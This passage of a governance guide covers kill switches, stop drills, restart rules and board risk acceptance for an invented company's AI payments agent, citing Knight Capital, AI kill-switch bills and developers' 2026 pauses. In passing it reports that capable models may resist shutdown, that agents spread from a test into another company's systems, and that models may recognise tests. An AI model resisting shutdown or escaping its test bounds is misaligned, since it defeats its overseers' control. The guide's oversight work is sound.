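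People took 21 of the 22 minutes. A faster switch could save less than a minute, while a clearer rule about when to stop might save ten. The company also has to specify in the rule who may give the order. *Shutdown Systems* reports that designers of CANDU nuclear reactors count on an operator to act only from 15 minutes after the first clear signal. For modern reactors, that period is eight hours or more for the accidents that the design must withstand. The company should likewise assume that nobody will stop the agent in the first 15 minutes, and rely on the hourly cap during that time.

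The 14 late payments are more serious than the slow decision. The switch had reported success, so in a real emergency staff would have believed the danger was over. The organiser finds that the gateway was checking its permission once a minute instead of before every payment. The engineers correct this, and the company repeats that part of the drill.

Someone other than the person who used the switch should confirm that it worked. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that an independent verifier check whether the related work has stopped. In the invented company, a member of the risk team compares the gateway's log with the bank's records. The verifier also checks whether the company can still make urgent payments from its other account.

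Missing evidence should not count as success. Zhu and Wang classify the work as "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown", and a timeout never changes "unknown" to "stopped". If the bank's records arrive the next morning, the drill's result is "unknown" until then. If a connected service cannot show what it is doing, the result stays "unknown", and the company has found a gap it needs to close.

### How drills mislead

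Staff watch the alarms more closely when they expect a drill, so an announced drill is a poor measure of how long they would take to notice a real emergency. A surprise drill during office hours has a similar weakness if experienced staff are always on duty then. The company should hold some drills at night, at weekends and when the person who usually handles emergencies is on holiday.

The load on the system during a drill also affects which faults the drill can detect. With an almost empty queue, a faulty gateway may produce no late payments. *Shutdown Systems* advises designers to make a shutdown system withstand the conditions of the event it is meant to control. For the payments agent, those could include a full queue, a slow network and dozens of alarms. If the login page for the credential switch takes five minutes to load under those conditions, a drill on a quiet morning will not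 reveal the delay.

Preparing for a drill can also hide faults. If an engineer renews an expired certificate the day before a drill, the switch works, but it would have failed in an emergency just before the renewal. Staff should test the switch as they find it and record any repair they make beforehand as a failure. Otherwise, the company will underestimate how often its switches break.

A drill on a copy of the system can be useful practice, but it does not show that the live credentials are correct or that the bank will recognise the caller. The bank switch is especially easy to neglect because testing it requires the bank to take part, and a drill that stops before anyone phones the bank does not test it.

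Repeated drills with duplicate invoices mainly teach staff to recognise duplicate invoices, so the organiser should vary the fault. Some drills should involve a false alarm, because staff also need practice in deciding not to stop the agent. If managers judge a team only by its fastest drill time, the team may choose easy drills or stop the agent without looking at the evidence.

A successful drill can leave a switch broken if staff forget to restore a credential, remove a temporary block or reconnect an alarm. The company ends each drill by checking that the agent can make an ordinary payment again and that both switches are ready for use.

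## Deciding who may order a stop and when the agent may restart

In the payments company's drill, the switch worked in one minute, but staff took 12 minutes to decide to use it. They can decide faster if the company has already settled who may order a stop and which signs justify one. The company also needs rules for restarting, because the pressure to resume payments begins as soon as the agent stops.

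### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost more than $460 million. The software was not AI, but, like the payments agent, it spent the firm's money faster than people could follow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the morning's events.

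A technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order servers but missed the eighth. The old code on that server kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring program did not display that limit, raise an alarm or block further orders.

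Knight's technology team then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Disconnecting after five minutes would have prevented most of the trades, though Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Because of this case, the invented company's rule is that staff stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards, unless the possible loss is small.

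### Who holds the switches

The company gives its two switches to people in different reporting lines. The security staff on duty hold the credential switch and report to the head of technology. The accounts payable staff on duty hold the bank switch and report to the finance director. If both groups reported to the finance director, one person who wanted every invoice paid by the end of the month could talk both groups out of ordering a stop.

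| Who (invented) | May stop the agent? | May approve a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff on duty | Yes, alone | No |
| Accounts payable staff on duty | Yes, alone | No |
| Engineers who maintain the agent | Yes, by calling either duty team | No, but they give evidence |
| Finance director and head of risk, or their named deputies | Yes, by calling either duty team | Yes, but only together |

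Either duty team can stop the agent without a manager's permission, and neither can cancel the other's stop. One person can order a stop but restarting takes two, because an unnecessary stop delays payments for some hours, while a premature restart could send more money to the wrong accounts.

People who are allowed to stop something may still not do it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothes caught in the steps. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could have used. He died ten days later. When everyone is allowed to act, each person can assume that somebody else will, so the company names the people responsible for each shift and has them practise.

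At least two people from each team must be reachable at any hour. At night, the lower payment cap limits the loss while someone wakes up and logs in.

### What should trigger a stop

The hourly caps and the paired alarms already stop the agent automatically. People have to deal with the faults these miss, such as when a supplier reports that its money went to an unknown account.

To write the rules for such cases, the company can compare the cost of stopping with the cost of waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *L* the money a real fault would cost while staff investigate, and *C* the cost of a stop. Stopping first is cheaper on average when *p × L* is greater than *C*, or:

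*p > C ÷ L*

Suppose that a stop costs €5,000 in staff time and late-payment charges, and that an investigation takes ten minutes. Both figures are invented.

| Suspected fault | Possible loss in ten minutes | Stop first if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment is wrong, at the agent's top speed | €500,000, where the cap halts it | 1% |
| Every payment is wrong, at its usual pace | €62,500 | 8% |
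| One payment in ten is wrong, at its usual pace | €6,250 | 80% |

If the agent may be sending every payment to the wrong account, staff should stop it even when they think the alarm is probably false. If only one payment in ten seems wrong, they can reasonably investigate for ten minutes. Every investigation needs a deadline, though, because the possible loss grows while the agent keeps running. After an hour in this second case, it would be €37,500, and a chance of about 13% that the alarm is real would be enough to justify a stop.

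Nobody can estimate these chances accurately during an alarm, so the company does the calculation in advance and gives staff plain instructions:

- stop the agent at once if a supplier or the bank reports money in an unknown account
- stop it at once if the bank's records show payments that the gateway's log does not
- stop it if nobody can explain an alarm within five minutes.

The risk team writes these instructions because accounts payable has an interest in keeping the agent running. Perez finds the same conflict of interest in AI law, where the regulated company often decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold for a stop.

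### Protecting people who stop the agent by mistake

Staff who follow these rules will cause many unnecessary stops. When they stop the agent at an 8% chance of a real fault, about 92% of those stops will find no fault, but each will still have been the right decision. A manager who judged staff by whether each stop found a fault would teach them to wait.

The company promises in writing that nobody will lose pay, a bonus or a promotion for stopping the agent in good faith. It pays for the stop from a central budget rather than the team's. After each stop, reviewers ask what the person knew at the time and whether the alarm could have been clearer. If a year passes without a false alarm, the risk team checks whether staff are waiting too long to stop the agent.

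The promise does not cover someone who stops payments to annoy a colleague. Perez notes a similar rule on railways, where pulling an emergency control without reasonable cause is an offence punishable by a fine.

The law may not protect staff from retaliation for stopping an agent. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Those laws cover reports by people at AI developers, so they would not help a clerk who stops a payments agent.

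### Checking who gave the order

A stop order may also come by phone from a director, the bank or a public authority. Perez argues that someone has to check who the caller is and whether they have the authority to demand that particular action, because a system that obeys any plausible request "can be commandeered as easily as halted".

The switches already check the identity of the people on duty. When anyone else phones to ask for a stop, the person on duty calls them back at a number from a printed list. If that fails, the person on duty treats the call as a report, looks at the evidence, and may stop the agent on their own authority, so a failed identity check cannot block a justified stop.

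Nobody may order a restart by phone, so the worst an impostor could do by phone is stop the agent unnecessarily. A fraudster might still want that, hoping that staff will be careless when they pay invoices by hand, so the usual approvals apply during a halt.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of past incidents is the best available evidence on how often stops happen, although it has serious limits. Perez developed his coding rules on 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately coded the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

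Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled others by fixed rules. For the rest, he chose whichever answer was less favourable to his argument. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system. Institutions made most of the 241 stops that did occur.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
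|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A switch built into the system | 32 | 13% |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Which one was missing depended greatly on the kind of system.

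| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 86% |

For an organisation that runs agents, the last row is a weaker argument than it seems for building switches before writing policies. The 30 agentic cases without the technology involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system, and six cases are too few to show much about software that pays invoices. An organisation also controls its own agent's credentials and bank account, so it should find a stop easier to build than the maker of a self-driving car would.

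Agentic systems were also stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

The coding is only moderately reliable. Before Perez settled the disagreements, the two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. The corresponding kappa scores, which allow for chance agreement, were 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five. The comparison between agentic and other systems depends on the models' judgements of system autonomy, which were among the least reliable.

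The share of cases lacking legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing legal authority. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases with that label. If all 331 had instead counted as missing technology, which is an extreme assumption, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 28%.

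The 80% without a stop is also hard to generalise. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many systems that someone quietly stopped before they did harm. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already over. The figure therefore describes publicly reported AI failures and does not measure the chance that a company's own kill switch would fail.

### Who outside the company can order a stop

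Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make it seven of 28. Only three of the seven deal with stopping a system while it is running, and none of the forty specifies who may authorise its return to service.

| Rule | What it provides | Status |
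|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state | Law, but the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it in certain cases | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Law |
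| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Government agencies can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | In force |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Authorities can require a system's suspension after a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The government could order large developers to restrict or shut down their systems | A bill, not law by early October 2026 |

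Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button or similar procedure, but no public authority may use it. The Act does not define a safe state. If an organisation has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the user often lacks the means to discover the risk.

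Annex III does not list paying companies' invoices among its uses, so these duties probably do not cover the payments agent. The company can still adopt the duty to suspend as its own rule. Article 93 could affect the company more directly, because an order against a model's developer could make the agent's model unavailable.

The United States has no AI law that lets an authority halt a running system, according to Perez. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would create that power. Congress's records show that it was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system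 down.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a loss of control. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

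Supporters quoted by the office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, say that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems, and argue that customers will prefer developers who can. Critics have raised practical problems. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that capable models may resist being switched off. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that depend on the model.

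Perez adds that the bill applies only after an incident, does not cover computing providers, and sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for resuming. He proposes that each order expire unless the authority renews it, and that each order state who may certify that the system is ready to restart.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, yet that attack began in a test. A court might decide that the test ended when the agents reached another company's systems, but the bill does not specify when a test ends. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack.

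Other bills would do less to stop a running system. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Moran, who also supports the kill switch bill, had earlier proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte have a separate bill, the FRONTIER AI Act. In 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required shutdown capabilities, but the state has since sought expert advice on emergency shutoffs. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

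None of these measures would make the firms behind an agent help each other stop it. Perez recalls that security firms, internet registries and service providers had to work together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The invented company therefore includes a duty to help with a stop, and an emergency contact, in its contracts with the model's developer and the cloud provider.

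### When customers lose the model

A government can also stop a company's agent without knowing the agent exists, by restricting access to the model it runs on. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

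The government pointed to a way to bypass the models' safeguards but published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July.

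If the payments agent had run on Fable, the company would have lost it for 12 full working days. In that time, 24,000 payments worth about €36 million would have fallen due. The company would have had no fault to repair and no say in the order, and it could not have known when the model would return.

The company can prepare by testing a second model from another developer. A person must make the switch, because a harness that changed models automatically could also keep the agent running after the company had ordered a stop. Two people approve the switch, as they would a restart, and the agent begins with lower limits because its new model has a shorter record. The company also lists the payments it would make by hand first, such as those to suppliers that could halt its production.

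### Conditions for restarting

The finance director and the head of risk approve a restart only if the agent meets four conditions.

| Condition | Evidence the invented company requires |
|---|---|
| Staff understand the cause | They can produce the fault on a copy of the system and explain why the controls missed it |
| The repair works | Someone who did not write it repeats the failed case and the tests it could affect |
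| Staff have reconciled the unfinished work | Every payment since the fault began is marked as paid, cancelled or recalled, and none as unknown |
| The limits start low | The gateway enforces them, and two people must approve each increase |

Knight shows how a company can meet the first condition too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added a checklist item but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its controls could stop wrong orders from other systems. Knight suffered the far larger loss ten months later. After a fault in the payments agent, staff should therefore ask which other agents and programs could fail in the same way.

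Sometimes nobody can find the cause, particularly when a model makes a mistake once and then handles the same invoice correctly. The company may then restart the agent without the power that allowed the harm. The board decides whether to restore that power while the cause is still unknown.

The old payment queue needs particular care because some of its payments may be wrong, a clerk may have paid others by hand during the halt, and approvals expire after four hours. Staff compare the queue with the bank's records, remove anything already paid, and ask for new approvals where the rules require them. They also cancel the credentials the agent held before the stop and issue new ones.

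The agent then returns through the reduced stages that the company already uses.

| Stage (invented) | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|
| Read only | The agent's records match those of the gateway and the bank |
| Propose only | People check 300 proposed payments and find no errors |
| Restricted, up to €2,000 to accounts it has paid before | Staff match every payment to the bank's records for two working days |
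| Normal | The two approvers confirm the full limits, and internal audit receives the file |

A rare fault can go undetected even after 300 clean results, so the restricted stage comes next. If the same fault returns at any stage, staff stop the agent and the process starts again.

A backlog will tempt managers to skip stages. After a halt of two working days, 4,000 payments would be waiting, and another 2,000 would arrive each day. Even at full limits, the hourly cap allows only about 2,670 payments of average size in an eight-hour day, so the agent would take six working days to catch up, and longer at reduced limits. The company should pay urgent invoices by hand rather than raise the cap, since the agent is least proven just after a repair.

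AI developers' own interruptions in 2026 followed no common procedure. Perez describes three that differ in who decided and what had to change.

| | Anthropic's withdrawal in June | OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's pause in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | All access to two models | The model's release | Internal work on the Astra model that did not meet stronger security controls |
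| Who decided | The US government, by directive | OpenAI, under protest, at the government's request | OpenAI |
| Condition for resuming | A classifier that blocked the known method | No published test in Perez's account | The stronger controls, for each activity |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, after a delay of about two weeks. In August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. It moved Astra to isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools, and continued developing it there.

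The August pause is the more useful of OpenAI's two examples for the invented payments company because it tied restarting each activity to a specific control. But the word "pause" can mislead people when development continues. The company therefore lists what its agent can still do whenever it announces that the agent has stopped or restarted.

Anthropic met a clear technical condition before access resumed in June, and the government checked the repair first. But the test covered one known method, so it could not show that the safeguards would withstand others. In August, Anthropic also disclosed that it had undone some training of its Mythos Preview model in February and frozen some of its training environments in April. It had announced neither at the time, so developers' public statements are an incomplete record of how often they stop and what they require before resuming.

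## Recording the board's acceptance of the remaining risk

The finance director and the head of risk can restart the payments agent after a fault, but only the board can decide whether the invented company should run it at all. To decide whether to accept the remaining risk, the board considers what the agent is allowed to do, which controls failed in the review and how long staff take to stop it. The board records its decision so that others can check it later.

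### What the board decides and what it leaves to managers

A board that meets every two months can decide how much the company is willing to lose, but it can't adjust an agent's limits from week to week. The invented company's board caps the loss from any one fault at €3 million. Managers may change the agent's settings as long as the worst credible loss does not exceed that cap.

| Decision (invented) | Who makes it |
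|---|---|
| Put a strict-tier agent into service, or renew its acceptance | The board |
| Set the most that one fault may cost the company | The board |
| Operate with an open finding graded high | The board |
| Restore a power after a fault that nobody can explain | The board |
| Accept the risk of a standard-tier agent | The finance director and the head of risk, together |
| Change a limit within the board's maximum | The finance director and a member of the risk team |
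| Stop an agent | Staff on duty, alone |

Nobody may accept a critical finding. The finance director sits on the board and gives evidence about the agent but does not vote on it, because the savings from the agent appear in the finance department's budget.

Popovski, in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, similarly advises boards and executives, on behalf of the Governance Institute of Australia, to approve a statement of authority for each agent. The statement should cover the decisions the agent may make, its thresholds, when it must refer a matter to someone, and what only people may decide. Without one, he argues, an organisation can't show that an agent's action was within its authorised scope. A large company may have hundreds of agents, so its board should probably read only the statements for the strict tier.

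Popovski also calls a kill switch the option of last resort. A board should not copy that phrase into its record, because staff who read it might hesitate to stop the payments agent.

### What a board cannot accept

A board that accepts a risk agrees that the company may suffer a loss, but it can't agree to a loss on behalf of anyone else. If the agent sends a stranger €9,000 meant for a supplier, the company usually still owes the supplier that money, even if the board has signed an acceptance of the risk.

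The board can't accept a breach of the law. Some of the company's suppliers are sole traders, so their bank details are personal data under EU law, and the company must protect them and report serious leaks. Where the law is unclear, the board can accept the risk that its lawyers have misread it, and the record should include their advice. If the lawyers are sure a practice is illegal, the company has to end it.

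The record therefore needs to list harm to outsiders separately and state what the company will do about it. The invented company promises that if a supplier's money goes astray, it will pay the supplier within two working days and cover the supplier's costs from the delay, so that suppliers don't lose money because of a decision to use the agent that they had no say in.

Telling people about a risk does not mean they have consented to it. *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (The Irish Times, October 2026) reported that Anthropic included that warning in the prospectus for its planned share sale. Investors who dislike the risk can decline to buy the shares, but everyone else would face it anyway.

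### The authorisation decision in US government systems

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes how a US federal agency decides whether to let an information system operate. Other organisations can choose to follow it. One senior person, the authorising official, makes the decision. Only this official can accept the risk, and they can't delegate that responsibility.

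The official receives an evidence package that includes the plans describing the controls, the assessors' reports, and a list of unfinished repairs with deadlines. The official also consults whoever oversees risk across the organisation, because systems often depend on one another. The official can then require repairs, authorise the system or refuse. A refusal keeps a new system out of service and halts one that is already running.

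An authorisation states the decision, its conditions, its end date and any events that should prompt a new review. The system's owner must acknowledge and follow the conditions, and the official must keep checking that the owner does. If the owner breaks a condition or fails to maintain effective monitoring, the official can withdraw the authorisation.

NIST also has assessors add the results of a new test to their report without changing the original results, so a later repair can't hide an earlier failure. The payments company's report still shows that 2 of 25 payments went ahead with both approvals from one login. Below that, it shows that the repaired software passed all 60 repeat tests, though its failure rate could still be about 5%.

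An organisation can replace the end date with continuous authorisation once it has completed a full initial review and its monitoring is good enough to keep the official informed. The payments agent is too new for this, so its acceptance has an end date.

Companies that buy an agent can learn from NIST's rules on shared systems. Under these rules, a customer organisation may rely on the provider's evidence package instead of repeating all the tests. But it must consider how old the evidence is and whether its own environment differs, and it must separately accept the risk to its own operations. Even if a supplier assured the invented company that an agent was acceptably safe, the company would still have to decide whether to let the agent spend €3 million a day.

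NIST relies on one named person to accept the remaining risk. A board decides as a group, so each director may assume that another has read the evidence. The invented company therefore asks one director to read the whole package and tell the others whether the summary is fair. The minutes record how each director voted.

### The yearly certificate for stockbrokers

The SEC uses a different model for stockbrokers with direct market access. Its Rule 15c3-5 requires these firms to review the effectiveness of their risk controls at least once a year, following written procedures, according to the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The chief executive must then certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5* adds that the firm must keep the procedures and the documents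 from each review.

| | NIST's authorisation | Rule 15c3-5 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the signatory does | Accepts a risk | Vouches for a fact |
| Can the signatory attach conditions? | Yes | The rule does not provide for any |
| How long it lasts | Until its end date, or under continuous review | The chief executive repeats it every year |
| Who must follow it | US federal agencies | Brokers and dealers with market access |

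The payments company's board accepts the risk for a limited period, and before each renewal the chief executive certifies that the controls listed in the last record still work and that the review took place. The certificate gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask questions before signing.

An executive can sign a certificate without noticing what it leaves out. Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight Capital when it lost more than $460 million in 2012. The SEC found in its order against Knight that the certificate its chief executive signed that March stated only that Knight had processes to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive had not noticed the drafting error. The invented company therefore requires its chief executive to attach the results of the latest stop test and the list of open findings, because these are harder to sign without reading.

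### The worst credible loss

In the first draft of its record, the company put the worst credible loss at €500,000, because the gateway halts the agent if it would send more than that in an hour. But at the time, staff checked a sample of payments only at the end of each eight-hour day. A fault that stayed just below the hourly cap could therefore send out up to €4 million before anyone looked, which exceeded the board's maximum of €3 million.

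The board therefore requires a second check at midday. Two people compare 30 random payments with the original documents, which takes them an hour. If a fault began at 8:00, it could run for five hours before they finished, so the most it could cost is:

*5 hours × €500,000 = €2.5 million*

The board also forbids the agent to pay anyone outside the working day, since a fault overnight could add as much as €50,000 an hour to losses. Managers may still raise the hourly cap on busy days, but only to €600,000, because five hours at that rate would cost €3 million.

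A sample can miss a fault that affects only some payments. If one payment in ten is wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong payment. If one in 100 is wrong, staff would need ten samples, which would take five working days, for a 95% chance. By then the loss would be about €150,000 at the agent's usual pace, which is less than the more common fault would cost before it was found.

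The calculation assumes that staff will recognise a wrong payment. They may miss a false invoice backed by a well-forged delivery record, and a fraudster could use the same method for months. The board's record should explicitly include this limitation alongside the total. The total also leaves out any money the company might recover, because recoveries are uncertain and slow.

### How likely the loss is

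A board will want to know how likely a €2.5 million loss is, but usually nobody knows. Suppose the agent has worked for 60 days in its present form without a serious fault. By the 3/*n* rule from the review, that record can't rule out a 5% chance of a serious fault on any given day, or about one every 20 working days. Even a full year of 250 working days without one couldn't rule out a rate of about three a year.

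The company doesn't know enough to record the likelihood as "low". The record should instead give the number of days without an incident, the highest incident rate consistent with that number, and the reasons to expect a lower or higher rate. The directors should then ask whether the company could survive the loss if it happened next month. If it couldn't, an unmeasured belief that the loss is unlikely is a poor reason to go ahead.

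Larger organisations have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals partly with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It rates the dangers in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which readers may take to mean different probabilities. Such ratings can still show a change. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

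The same report has a section on how its assessment could be wrong, which includes the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. The payments company can add a similar list. Its 60 clean days included no year-end rush and only a few invoices in languages that the staff checking them read poorly.

### Open findings, rejected options and dissent

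Before accepting an open finding, the directors should ask why nobody has fixed it. In the invented company, an old credential that could edit purchase orders still worked when the papers reached the board. Engineers could cancel it in an afternoon, so the board required them to do so before its acceptance took effect. A second finding, that the supplier could change the model without notice, was harder to fix. The reviewers had graded it moderate, and the board accepted it for three months while managers negotiated a new contract.

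The record should also describe a less autonomous arrangement and explain why the board rejected it. For example, the payments agent could propose every payment and leave the decision to people. This would take 33 hours of staff time a day, costing about €330,000 a year at a hypothetical €40 an hour, and tired approvers would miss errors. A later board can use these figures to tell when the reasons no longer apply. If the volume fell to 200 payments a day, people could approve them all in under three and a half hours.

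The record of acceptance is also where the company explains why it is departing from the joint guidance's advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invented board does so because the caps keep the worst loss within what the company can afford. Recording this reason lets readers examine it, even if they disagree.

A summary written by one person can easily leave out dissent. Anthropic (2025) published its pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might commit sabotage together with two reviews it had requested, one from METR and one from an internal team that tests its safety arguments. The payments company similarly attaches objections in the objectors' own words. Its head of security wanted an hourly cap of €400,000, which would have reduced the worst loss to €2 million. The board refused because the agent usually pays about €375,000 an hour, so the cap would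 have halted it on any busy morning.

An entry of "none" under dissent is useful only if the record also lists who was asked. The invented company asks the reviewers, the security team, the engineers and the staff who approve payments, and lets them answer without going through their managers.

### Conditions, expiry and events that end the acceptance

A condition should state what must happen, by when, who is responsible and how someone else can tell whether it happened. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, described the report that would show whether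 it had met the goal, and said it was moderately confident of success. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October.

Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. A board's conditions need to be stricter, so its acceptance of the remaining risk ends if the payments company fails to meet any one of them.

Someone also has to check that each safeguard in the record is switched on everywhere. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. A board that had accepted a risk because of such filters would have relied on a safeguard missing from part of the company's work. At the payments company, a member of the risk team tests each listed control every month and sends the results to the director who read the evidence.

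The board's acceptance expires after six months, and the company enters the expiry date in the payment gateway so that it is enforced. If the board hasn't renewed the acceptance by then, the agent can only propose payments for people to approve. Payments continue, but they slow down enough to make a missed renewal hard to overlook.

An organisation that struggles to meet a deadline may be tempted to move it. In the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). That may have been sensible, but an extension looks better if the board grants it before the old deadline passes and gives its reason.

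Some events, such as a new model or a failed stop test, should end the acceptance before it expires. The record has to define these events precisely and name who decides whether one has occurred. This can be hard, as a recent case at Anthropic shows. The company's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest released model did not meet this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

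The payments company could face a similar ambiguity if the supplier described a new version of its model as a minor update. The record therefore defines a new model as any change of version name, or any marked change in the model's replies to a fixed set of test invoices. The risk team decides whether either has happened, because accounts payable would prefer to keep the agent running.

### The completed record

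The table shows the payments agent's record beside a weak version that a busy company might produce. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Completed record | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Pays approved suppliers' invoices. The head of accounts payable owns it | "Makes finance more efficient" |
| Delegated authority and limits | €10,000 a payment, 20 payments a minute and €500,000 an hour, in working hours only. No power to change bank details | "Pays invoices within agreed limits" |
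| Worst credible loss | €2.5 million, which is five hours at the hourly cap, before recoveries. Suppliers may also wait up to two days for their money | "Limited by the payment cap" |
| Likelihood | Unknown. 60 clean days can't rule out a serious fault every 20 working days | "Low" |
| Open findings | One moderate: the supplier can change the model without notice | "No major issues" |
| Reviewer's independence | Internal audit led the review, and its staff are company employees. The audit committee hired an outside firm for the attack tests | "Independently reviewed" |
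| Stop tests | 22 minutes from the first bad payment to the halt, then 14 late payments. No late payments in the repeat test after the repair | "Kill switch in place" |
| Less autonomous option | People approve every payment. Rejected because it takes 33 hours a day and tired approvers miss errors | "Manual work is impractical" |
| Dissent | The head of security wanted a cap of €400,000. Statement attached | "None" |
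| Conditions | Two sample checks a day from the start. A contract that requires notice of model changes within three months | "Management will monitor the agent" |
| Expiry | Six months after the vote, when the gateway stops the agent from paying without approval | "Reviewed periodically" |
| Events that end the acceptance | A new model, tool or power, a failed stop test, a missed condition, or more than €100,000 in wrong payments | "Significant changes" |

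An auditor could check almost every entry in the middle column against a log, a contract or a test result. The entries in the right column are comfortable to sign because they are too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

The completed version still takes only a few minutes to read. The evidence belongs in an attachment, because directors are less likely to read a long document closely, and its length may suggest more care than anyone took.

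### How Anthropic decides and reports

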